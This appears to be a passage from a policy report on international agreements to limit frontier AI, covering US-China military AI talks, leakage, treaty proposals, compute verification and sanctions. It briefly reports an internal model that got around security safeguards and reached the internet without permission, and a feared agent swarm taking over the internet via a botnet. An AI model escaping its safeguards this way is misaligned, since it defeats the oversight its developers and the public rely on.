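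The difference matters because human involvement could mean many things. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether someone could simply approve an operation as a whole, or whether a commander would have to confirm every attack. The word "major" is also open to interpretation. It might not cover a drone that picks out and destroys a single truck by itself, which is the kind of autonomy armies are now introducing.

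Xi and President Biden had made a narrower agreement in November 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing. If Bessent's account is right, the Shenzhen understanding covers far more weapons, but it is much less certain what either side has promised.

The dialogue's next session was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither government seems to have published an account of it.

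### Signing a norm and acting on it

A government can easily sign a statement that describes what it already does or that nobody can check. A norm has changed conduct only if someone acts differently because of it. The best evidence is a sacrifice, made after the commitment, that self-interest doesn't explain. For example, members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

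There is very little evidence of this kind for military AI. On 30 September, five days after the summit in Washington, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. Neither plan clearly breaks the understanding that Bessent described. But both armies would be under pressure to give people less time to think, and Liao expects that commanders without clear limits could come to rely on the machine's recommendation.

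Compliance is also harder to check than with mines. An army can update a drone's software so that it no longer needs its pilot to confirm a target before attacking, and nobody outside the army can see the change. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The record of AI companies is better documented and more mixed. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and filters against requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model needed these measures, but it could not rule this out, and its policy required caution. It added the filters even though they use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions. In March 2025, by contrast, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available for several weeks without publishing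 a safety report.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping their voluntary promises to the Biden administration. The average score was 53% overall but 17% on protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. Some of these companies may protect their weights well without disclosing it, so the study measures openness better than security. But another government that wanted to rely on the promises would have had only the same public disclosures as evidence.

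Some Chinese developers have recently become cautious about releasing models with hacking abilities, which also puts them at a disadvantage because they compete through open models. But this caution coincided with China's proposed export ban, so Beijing probably influenced it more than any international norm did.

The incident channel has not yet faced a public test, and a government may not answer when the other tries to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and China declined. If one government used the new channel to report that a model from its own country had got out of control, before the other government had found out, that would be a clear sign that the channel had changed how governments behave.

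## Why limits in a few countries do not hold on their own

Suppose the United States and China agreed to stop training models above a certain size, and both complied, but no other country joined. The argument that this would eventually fail has four steps. Developers in the two countries would lose sales and progress. Developers elsewhere would keep improving their models. Some of the forbidden work and the people who do it would move to countries where it was still legal. If someone there built a dangerous system, the harm would reach the countries that had stopped.

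In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They think an agreement between the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years, until the next developer caught up. They conclude that a halt has to cover every country. All four authors work at MIRI and want to hold off superintelligence for decades if necessary, so they need a limit to last longer than someone who wants an extra year for safety tests would.

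Hacking is the clearest case of harm that crosses borders. Australia had no part in building the OpenAI agents that got into one of its government's data portals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. By contrast, a country that limits AI to protect jobs or privacy can get much of the benefit by itself, because it controls what its own employers and shops may use.

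### Leakage

Climate economists call it leakage when a limit in one place pushes emissions up somewhere else. If the European Union charges cement makers for their carbon, some production may move to countries without a charge:

leakage rate = rise in emissions abroad ÷ cut in emissions at home

If Europe cuts its emissions by 10 million tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 3 million as a result, the leakage rate is 30%. Leakage can also happen without any factory moving, because when Europe burns less oil, the price falls and other countries buy more. Since January 2026, the EU has matched its own carbon price with a charge on imports such as cement and steel to reduce leakage.

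If only a few countries limit AI, development could move elsewhere in two ways. A developer could move a training run to a data centre abroad, or American companies could buy fewer chips, leaving Nvidia with more to sell to other countries unless export controls prevented those sales. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, and points out that fewer new models would mean fewer orders for his company.

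Researchers could leave too, though few have left the United States so far. Qian cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them still did. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments. But these figures come from years when the most advanced work was legal in the United States. A ban on that work would remove one of the main reasons to stay, and a rich country with plenty of chips might make a better offer than Chinese laboratories can.

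Leakage can undermine a limit on AI more than it undermines a climate policy. A tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever it comes from, so a climate policy with 30% leakage still achieves 70% of its aim. But if the aim is that nobody builds a certain kind of AI system, a single project abroad can defeat it, even if 99% of the world's compute stays within the limit.

### The weakest link

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this kind of problem in 1983 with an imaginary low-lying island, where each resident builds the stretch of dyke along their own land. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so a resident who builds higher than that protects nobody. Everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant:

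safety of the group = lowest of s₁, s₂, …, sₙ

With AI, the careful participants still matter a little, because they can have accidents too. Suppose ten developers each train a powerful model. Nine of them have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster that affects everyone, and the tenth has a 10% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is:

1 − 0.999⁹ × 0.9 ≈ 10.8%

If the nine careful developers made their models perfectly safe, the total would fall only to 10%. If the careless one halved its risk, the total would fall to 5.9%.

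Weakest-link problems, in which a single country can bring about the disaster, are in one respect easier to solve than climate change. A country that cheats on a climate agreement saves money and still gets most of the benefit. In a weakest-link problem, the cheat suffers too, so a country has good reason to hold back as long as it expects every other country to. Rich countries that had got rid of smallpox helped vaccinate people in poorer ones, because no country could safely stop vaccinating until the disease was gone everywhere.

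Countries may not trust each other enough to hold back. Suppose full safety is worth 10 to each country but requires all of them to hold back, which means each giving up benefits worth 3. A country should then join if it sees more than a 30% chance that all the others will keep their promise. If each of the others is 95% reliable, that chance is 90% with two other countries, 60% with ten and only 21% with 30. The example leaves out the benefit of winning the race, which may tempt a government that believes its own system would be safe.

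### How long outsiders would need

Suppose the countries in an agreement train nothing larger than today's largest run, and outsiders can use a hundredth of that run's compute. By the waiting formula for smaller budgets, the outsiders would match its result in about 4.2 years if efficiency triples every year, or 2.6 years if it rises sixfold every year. An agreement might also slow research that everyone shares, for example if companies in the participating countries ran fewer large experiments and published less. If efficiency then grew by a factor of only 1.5 a year, the wait would be about 11 years.

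All three results assume that the outsiders never get more compute. The table shows what happens if they do.

| Yearly rise in efficiency | Outsiders' compute stays the same | It doubles every year | It grows fivefold every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 11.4 years | 4.2 years | 2.3 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 1.4 years |

Slowing research from a threefold to a 1.5-fold yearly gain provides seven extra years if those outside the limits can't get more chips, but only seven months if their compute grows fivefold a year. Limits on research are therefore much more effective when combined with controls on chips.

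If the largest run used 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundredth of it would take only about 2,900 H100s running for 100 days. South Korea's planned 10,000 Vera Rubin chips would provide well over that much computing power.

The formula assumes steady growth, but a country with money could catch up suddenly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a country outside the agreement that is far behind and then acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build. The country would still need engineers and data, but it would no longer have to wait for training to get cheaper.

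Changing other assumptions could lengthen or shorten the wait. The example assumes that outsiders can use every improvement in methods as soon as it appears, but they would wait longer if companies kept their methods secret. It leaves out distillation, theft and downloaded weights, all of which would shorten the wait. It also assumes that the danger begins with today's best model. If it began only at a level that needs ten times as much compute, outsiders with fixed compute would need another 2.1 years if methods improved threefold each year, or 1.3 years if they improved sixfold.

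### Restraint among companies in 2026

Competition limits what AI companies will do alone, just as it limits countries. In January 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed at the World Economic Forum that they would prefer slower development, but both doubted that an international agreement was feasible, as Finke recounts. In February, Anthropic weakened its 2023 safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company now promises to pause when its safeguards fall short only if it has a significant lead over its competitors. The change is understandable, because a careful company that stops while others continue removes only its own share of the danger, but it makes the promise weakest when competitors are close behind.

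In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It said that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks (quoted in Reece, 2026). The letter's wording did not specify when to use that option.

According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI temporarily paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. The company later said the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. This is an example of the first step of the argument, although OpenAI has an interest in stressing the disadvantage because it wants common standards that would slow its rivals too.

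Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the same month. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Now, he argues, even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. His plan has three parts:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
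- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The evaluators are the only measure Anthropic committed to without waiting for others. They slow a company down only a little, whereas a company that limits its progress could lose its position if its rivals refused to follow.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported this but said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Under his approach, the most capable models would still be developed just as early.

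Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei's company was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questions whether the industry should police itself. A slowdown can benefit whoever is ahead, which gives competitors and foreign governments a reason to distrust Amodei's reasoning even if it is sound.

President Trump refused to slow AI development, saying the United States was ahead of China and had to stay there because "whoever wins AI wins", according to a Reuters report cited by Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, attacked Amodei's essay for the opposite reason, calling it an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. That criticism has some basis. Amodei wants to combine a slower pace with tighter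 restrictions on chips and distillation so that China can't overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, which makes it hard to present his plan to China as joint restraint.

Trump's refusal also matters because companies may need the government's permission to slow down together. A court might treat an agreement between competitors to slow down as illegal collusion, so without that permission, each company can safely promise only what it will do alone. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful.

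Anthropic went a little further on its own in November. It postponed pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, for its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*), a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. Smaller-scale research continues during the pre-training delay, which the company says it will extend if it isn't satisfied with its security by January (UA.News, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*).

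The six-week delay is shorter than most estimates of the American lead over China, so it stays within the limit Amodei set for slowing down. It may also have done Anthropic little harm. The company's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, but the rise is weak evidence of the delay's effect, because an investment firm recommended the shares that day and they joined a major share index. The engineers did not have to look for work elsewhere, as Anthropic had moved dozens of them from improving its models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

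Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a complete stop both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants Congress to limit the pace by law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei also thinks the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, but he considers Anthropic's safety standards far too low and thinks the company makes others race by racing to stay in front. An American law would bind American companies but not foreign developers working abroad.

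### The case for a small group

Very few countries can train a frontier model, and the United States and China hold most of the compute. Heim and Pilz argue in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that governments can address the most severe risks "at least for a time" by overseeing the developers with the most compute, whose models should be the first to have dangerous capabilities.

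Supporters of a small group want that time above all, because developers could use it to warn governments about what is coming and to build defences. The couple of years that Scher and colleagues describe is too short for a permanent ban, but it is about as much extra time as Amodei is asking for. A small group is also easier to trust, as the example with the 95% reliable countries shows, and two or three governments can negotiate faster than 190.

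In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose another kind of small group, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. It would enforce standards that distinguish military AI systems from civilian ones, such as distinct hardware or watermarks that others can verify. Companies would have good reason to join, because they want to win government contracts and keep their access to lucrative markets. But the cartel is meant to make military AI visible, and its members could still build increasingly capable models.

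Whether a small group of countries can cover most of the risk depends first on how far behind the next country is, and the evidence on this conflicts. A French model from April 2026 was about 16 months behind the American frontier on Epoch AI's index. With that gap, an agreement between the United States and China would have more than a year before anyone else matched the models that existed when it began. But Microsoft's figures put South Korea's best model less than a month behind China's. If they are right, the group needs to include South Korea from the start.

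The group also has to control the supply of chips, and the United States and China could not do that without help from Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If any outsider could order 100,000 chips, Finke's four months would be a better guide than the years in the table.

Members would also have to stop releasing the weights of their strongest models. If an agreement limited training but let Chinese companies publish any model they had already trained, non-members would get most of the capabilities of the most advanced models for free.

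Finally, limits on compute work only against dangerous models that need a lot of it. One exception Heim and Pilz mention is specialised models that predict how a virus's proteins interact with its host. These models could help someone develop a biological weapon and may need little compute to train. A small group of countries could do little about them, even with tight control of the largest data centres.

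The case for a small group therefore holds for one to several years, for dangers that appear only in the largest training runs. After that, it weakens each year unless the group grows, because outsiders need less and less compute.

### The case for a pause by the leader

ChinaTalk argues for an American slowdown even without an agreement, and bases its case on an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP calculates that this alone should put China about 13 months behind, and that distillation closes about half of that gap. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies also save money by waiting. For example, training data that American laboratories bought at a premium gets much cheaper within months.

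The 13 months are plausible. If methods improve threefold a year and everyone's compute grows fivefold, the waiting formula gives a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute almost the same lag:

ln(16) / ln(3 × 5) ≈ 1.02 years, or about 12 months

But the figures measure how far behind Chinese developers are, not how fast they move. If every American laboratory stopped improving its models today, Chinese developers would draw level in about seven months with as much help from American models as they get now, and in 13 or 14 months without any. The real figure would probably lie in between, perhaps a year on ChinaTalk's own numbers, because Chinese developers would have less to learn from American models as they caught up. This assumes that Chinese compute keeps growing as fast as before, so effective chip controls would lengthen the time.

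Partial restraint would cost the leader less. Each further step in capability takes several times as much compute, so American laboratories could give up a large share of theirs and lose only a little ground. With the same growth rates, halving their compute would cost them:

ln(2) / ln(15) ≈ 0.26 years, or about three months

Giving up 90% of compute would set laboratories back about ten months, which is longer than most estimates of the whole lead. The actual delay would be somewhat longer in both cases, because laboratories also need compute for experiments to find better methods.

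In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American laboratories keep building models but wait longer to release them. If they waited an extra six months, Chinese developers would also wait six months longer for new models to learn from, so the gap between their public models might hardly change. ChinaTalk acknowledges that this wouldn't slow the growth of capabilities. Nor would it address the danger that worries Amodei most, a laboratory using its best model internally to build an even more capable one. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period does address that danger, but it is very short.

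A pause by the leader in AI works only if all the strong American developers slow down together. If only one laboratory paused, Moonshot could switch to another laboratory's models, as it reportedly did when distillation got harder. The plan therefore still depends on the government that has refused.

The followers' dependence also has to last. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, and OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Both companies are judging their own work, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. Code is especially hard to protect because customers need to see the programs a model writes and the actions it takes.

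If the safeguards hold, the American lead should grow, and the United States could pause for longer without losing it. But the safeguards would already have deprived Chinese developers of most of what a pause would take away, so the pause itself would slow them less. A government planning a pause therefore can't assume both that safeguards will widen its lead and that a pause will slow its rivals as much as it would have without them.

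## How proposed agreements deal with countries that do not sign

A government that signs an agreement to limit AI gives something up immediately, while one that does not sign may gain. Published proposals differ widely in how they treat countries that do not sign. One hardly mentions them, and another would let members destroy those countries' data centres as a last resort.

### Four proposals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and regulating those above 10²¹. The ban would cover possession and use as well as training, so members would have to give up DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The treaty would take effect 60 days after any two countries ratified it, even if neither had trained a large model. Members could not transfer banned systems to anyone, but they could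 sell chips to countries outside the treaty. They would report suspected developers of highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests an international agency that would check how well each country supervises its AI developers. Countries that make advanced chips would sell them in large numbers only to countries that passed. Belfield calls this the Secure Chips Agreement and models it on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which makes exports of nuclear material conditional on inspections. Frontier training would continue under supervision. He expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China.

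Scher and colleagues drafted the strictest agreement, which is meant to hold off superintelligence. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval from American and Chinese inspectors for runs above 10²². Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. That limit would have ruled out the reasoning stage of R1's training, which took 147,000 chip-hours, or about 2 × 10²³ FLOP if the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed. Members would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to a monitored site. They would also ban research that makes general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train.

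Finke studied how a treaty should end rather than drafting one. He assumes that China and the members of NATO agree to cap training compute, while some countries with a smaller but real ability to build frontier models stay out.

| Proposal | What it limits | Who has to join | How members check | What happens to outsiders | Notice to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Systems above 10²⁴ FLOP | Any two countries | Self-reporting; inspections still to negotiate | No specific rules | 6 months |
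| Belfield | Unsupervised frontier training | The United States and chipmaking allies | Chip register, audits, an international agency | No large orders of the best chips | – |
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research | The United States and China, then everyone | Inspectors at declared sites | No AI chips or chipmaking machines; sanctions; force as a last resort | 12 months |
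| Finke | Compute per training run | NATO and China | Left open | Pressure to sign | 4 months |

NATO includes the Netherlands, where ASML makes its machines, but not Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, so in Finke's scenario three of the five places that could cut off the supply of chips have not signed. He chose this scenario as a pessimistic case, and expects the signatories to press others to join.

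### When an outsider catches up

A cap on compute doesn't stop progress even in the countries that obey it. As Finke notes, developers keep finding better methods and better data. If better methods divide the compute needed for a given result by g each year, a run at the cap improves accordingly:

equivalent compute after t years = cap × g^t

If training efficiency triples each year (g = 3), a run of 10²⁴ FLOP five years from now would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. If a ban on research slowed the yearly gain to a factor of 1.5, the same run would achieve only what takes about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. Members therefore have to keep lowering the cap, as Miotti expects, or restrict research as well.

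Countries that do not sign benefit from the same improvements but are not bound by the members' limit. If one of them buys enough chips for a training run at that limit, the members can stay under it and risk losing their lead, raise it together, or leave the agreement.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may be able to leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks the most likely example is a non-signatory gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories. But this rule applies only to changes the parties did not foresee, and states negotiating an AI treaty now can hardly claim they did not foresee this one. An explicit withdrawal clause would therefore be safer.

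The United States has left an arms control treaty before because of threats from non-members. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. When the United States left it in 2002, President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered protection against attacks by terrorists and "rogue states", none of which had ever been a party to it.

Finke bases the notice period on how fast an outsider could build: about four months at the record pace, or 12 for the fastest planned gigawatt site. He recommends four months' notice, which is shorter than in most of the 86 international agreements he uses for comparison. A simple sum shows why the length matters:

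outsider's head start = time to notice the building work + notice period − building time

If members notice an outsider's four-month project on its first day, a four-month notice period for withdrawal would let them start training at the same time as the outsider. Miotti's six-month period would put them two months behind, and the 12 months in the draft by Scher and colleagues would put them eight months behind. However, that draft doesn't treat withdrawal as a way to keep up. A country that leaves must first hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and the other members may attack it if it then works towards superintelligence. It is hard to see who could enforce this against the United States or China.

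Every month that members take to notice the project adds a month to the outsider's head start, but members would probably begin with better methods and more experienced staff. A gigawatt site would also give them plenty of time to respond. If the notice period for withdrawal were short, a government tired of the limits could cite any foreign construction site and withdraw by the next season. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically reach the frontier.

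He also wants the agreement to end after five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely allowing larger training runs. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

### What members can check

Members can agree to inspections, but a country that hasn't signed has no reason to let inspectors in, so members have to monitor it mostly from a distance.

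In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight sets of proposals for checking and enforcing an agreement. They distinguish between finding existing chips, tracking new ones, and preventing misuse of monitored chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as training gets cheaper.

Analysts can recognise a data centre in satellite images by its cooling equipment, and can also look for high power use, building permits and sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100s. They report that Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers sites with only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, and attributes another 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million or so belong to smaller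 companies or unknown owners. An intelligence agency could find more, but these figures suggest that many sites could stay hidden.

A site well below the satellite limit could break a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues assume that chips work with 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed. The table uses this assumption and their view of how easily members could find each site.

| H100s at the site | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Finding the site |
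|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Allowed without monitoring |

If methods improve threefold a year, then in two years 16 chips will need less than three months to match what 10²⁴ FLOP achieves today.

A more intrusive step is to make owners declare their chips and report every sale. Such a register misses chips that someone hid before it began. Remote location checks make it harder to lie about the rest. A server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so:

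greatest possible distance = 200,000 km/s × response time ÷ 2

A chip that answers within four milliseconds can be at most 400 kilometres away. But according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can answer from somewhere else, and chips probably need better security before members could rely on this method. A chip's location also doesn't show what the chip is doing.

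Members could make it harder to train large models by limiting the connections between chips. For example, they could put chips in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions, but the groups couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. Training methods that need less communication between chips would weaken this limit.

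Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared job and compare the results. This catches false declarations but not undeclared jobs, and it needs a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets. Most of these technical methods need years of development, though *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often replace them.

Scher and colleagues want inspectors on site from the start. Members could also request an inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours and up to 20 of these inspections per country each year. But the agreement's executive council would have to approve each request unanimously, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Both countries would also run their own intelligence operations, which would have to make up for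 any blocked inspections.

Whistleblowers can expose AI projects that site inspections miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that they could be effective even against a project split among small sites, because such a project would involve many accomplices. Scher and colleagues propose offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Whistleblowing is one of the few verification methods that also work on countries that have not signed, since an engineer can leave a country that admits no inspectors.

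Research is harder to check than training. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They propose interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs they approve, which would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. Even so, a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new kind of AI without anyone noticing.

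A country that does not sign could openly publish a better training method. Law-abiding developers in member countries might ignore it, but rule-breakers and other non-signatories would use it. A shortage of chips would reduce this danger but not remove it, since some useful methods work at any scale.

### The nuclear treaty and its holdouts

Under the NPT, which took effect in 1970, the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons by 1967 could keep them but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members gave up such weapons, accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and got access to civilian nuclear technology in return. About 190 states belong to the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it, and all three are believed to have nuclear weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

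The link between supply and inspection carries over well to AI, and may work even better for chips because fewer companies make them. Belfield notes that each type of controlled nuclear equipment and material has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced chips have only one to three. An AI agreement could also copy the offer of supervised peaceful use. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, members can buy and run AI chips as long as inspectors can see how they use them.

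The NPT counts as a success even though four nuclear-armed states are outside it, because many people in the 1960s feared there would be far more. But if a single superintelligence could harm everyone, one holdout would be enough to defeat an AI agreement. The physical requirements also differ. The computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls to a third of the previous year's level each year, while the uranium needed for a bomb does not. People can also send a model's weights over the internet, which they can't do with enriched uranium.

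Nuclear inspections also took a long time to set up. The IAEA began work in 1957, but its members did not agree on the standard terms for NPT inspections until the early 1970s. AI developers have gone from GPT-3 to today's models in less than half that time.

India's case shows two further problems. The first is that a country can use civilian technology for weapons. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The second is the pressure to make exceptions. The main suppliers tightened their export rules after the test, but in 2008 they allowed civilian nuclear trade with India, although it had still not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By then India was a large market and a useful partner for the United States. Members of an AI agreement would be under similar pressure to make exceptions for a big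 outsider, and other holdouts would see that they might get the same treatment without signing.

### The ozone treaty's trade rules

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has done better at getting countries to join. Finke counts 197 ratifications and no withdrawals. Its members stopped buying the controlled chemicals from non-members and later stopped selling to them. They also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners.

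Such a penalty grows as more countries join. Suppose a country values staying outside at 3, and losing all its trade in these goods would cost it 10. The country should join when:

members' share of the market × cost of losing all trade > benefit of staying out

In this example, that happens once members make up more than 30% of the market. The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until at least 11 countries, together accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so staying out was expensive from the start. By contrast, two countries with no AI industry could bring Miotti's treaty into force, in which case outsiders would lose very little.

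The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members, except those that could show they followed its rules. These limits were not enough to persuade poorer countries to join, as they had done little of the damage to the ozone layer. The protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 richer members agreed to set up a fund to help them pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

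An AI agreement would need to cover Taiwan's chip factories, but Taiwan can't join most treaties, so the agreement could make an exception for it. Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, although it is not a member of the NPT. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

Members could also agree that the treaty takes effect only after ratification by countries with, say, 90% of the world's AI compute and by all the main chip-supplying countries. Each could then be confident that it wasn't giving up its position alone, but one important supplier could delay the whole agreement.

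The effect of the trade ban would be harder to reproduce with AI. Companies could replace the banned chemicals and still sell refrigerators, but a more capable model has no substitute. A government that believes AI will decide who leads the world may also value staying out far more than the trade it would lose. If it puts that value at 15 in the example, it won't join even when every other country has. Members would also find software harder to stop at a port than refrigerators.

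### Rewards for joining

Members could offer non-signatories chips, cheap access to existing models, money or protection against AI-assisted attacks. This approach is the least likely to cause resentment, and most countries would probably find it attractive, because they want to use AI and have no plans to build a frontier model. It would be harder to satisfy a country like South Korea, which is funding its own frontier project.

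The reward for joining also has to be reliable. A promise of American access is less credible after the United States briefly cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models in June 2026. Chips in the member's own country would be more convincing than a subscription to American models. But a reward that makes a member more independent would also increase what it could do after leaving. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw, so their proposal would require unanimous approval from the executive council for transfers of chipmaking machines, even between members. They also consider devices that would let the council switch off a member's chips remotely, but these would bring back the dependence that governments want to escape.

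### Refusing to sell chips

Only three of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined include export controls on AI chips, and only one considers keeping non-members from renting chips in member countries. Yet the American export controls on China show that rented chips can replace a good part of what a country isn't allowed to buy.

Denying chips to non-members would cost most members little, but companies like Nvidia would lose customers. The main uncertainty is how long this would work. Belfield argues that chips are hard to stockpile because a developer with last year's generation soon falls behind, which is true as long as the most advanced AI keeps improving. If members stop at a cap, an outsider's old chips are enough to reach it, and they become more useful every year as methods improve. By the earlier estimate, an outsider with a hundredth of the compute of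 today's largest run could match that run in about four years, or 11 if limits on research slowed progress.

Denying chips to outsiders also gives them a reason to make their own. This matters most if China is an outsider, as in Belfield's first version. The agreement would then supervise only the United States and its allies, while China, the second-strongest developer, kept building models with chips from its own growing industry. Belfield points out that China could at least get chips by accepting checks, an option the American rules of 2024 did not offer. Since then the United States has sold China large numbers of chips without requiring checks, so it has less to offer in return for supervision.

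If both the United States and China joined an agreement, it could deny advanced chips to non-signatories much more effectively, because few countries could build an advanced chip industry if both opposed it. Koopmanschap and Barten think secret factories for frontier chips are infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years.

### Sanctions and force

If an outsider gets the chips anyway, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would have members begin with trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, members could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips or destroy them in a military strike. They would have to explain their reasons publicly and stop once the danger was over. The draft also forbids them to use the threat as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government.

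These limits are sensible, but their legal basis is weak. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which refers to defence against an armed attack, and many governments would not accept that a training run is one. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified strike, but countries outside the agreement would not. In Finke's scenario, Russia is outside the agreement. It could use its Security Council veto to block UN sanctions, and its nuclear weapons would make it extremely dangerous to attack.

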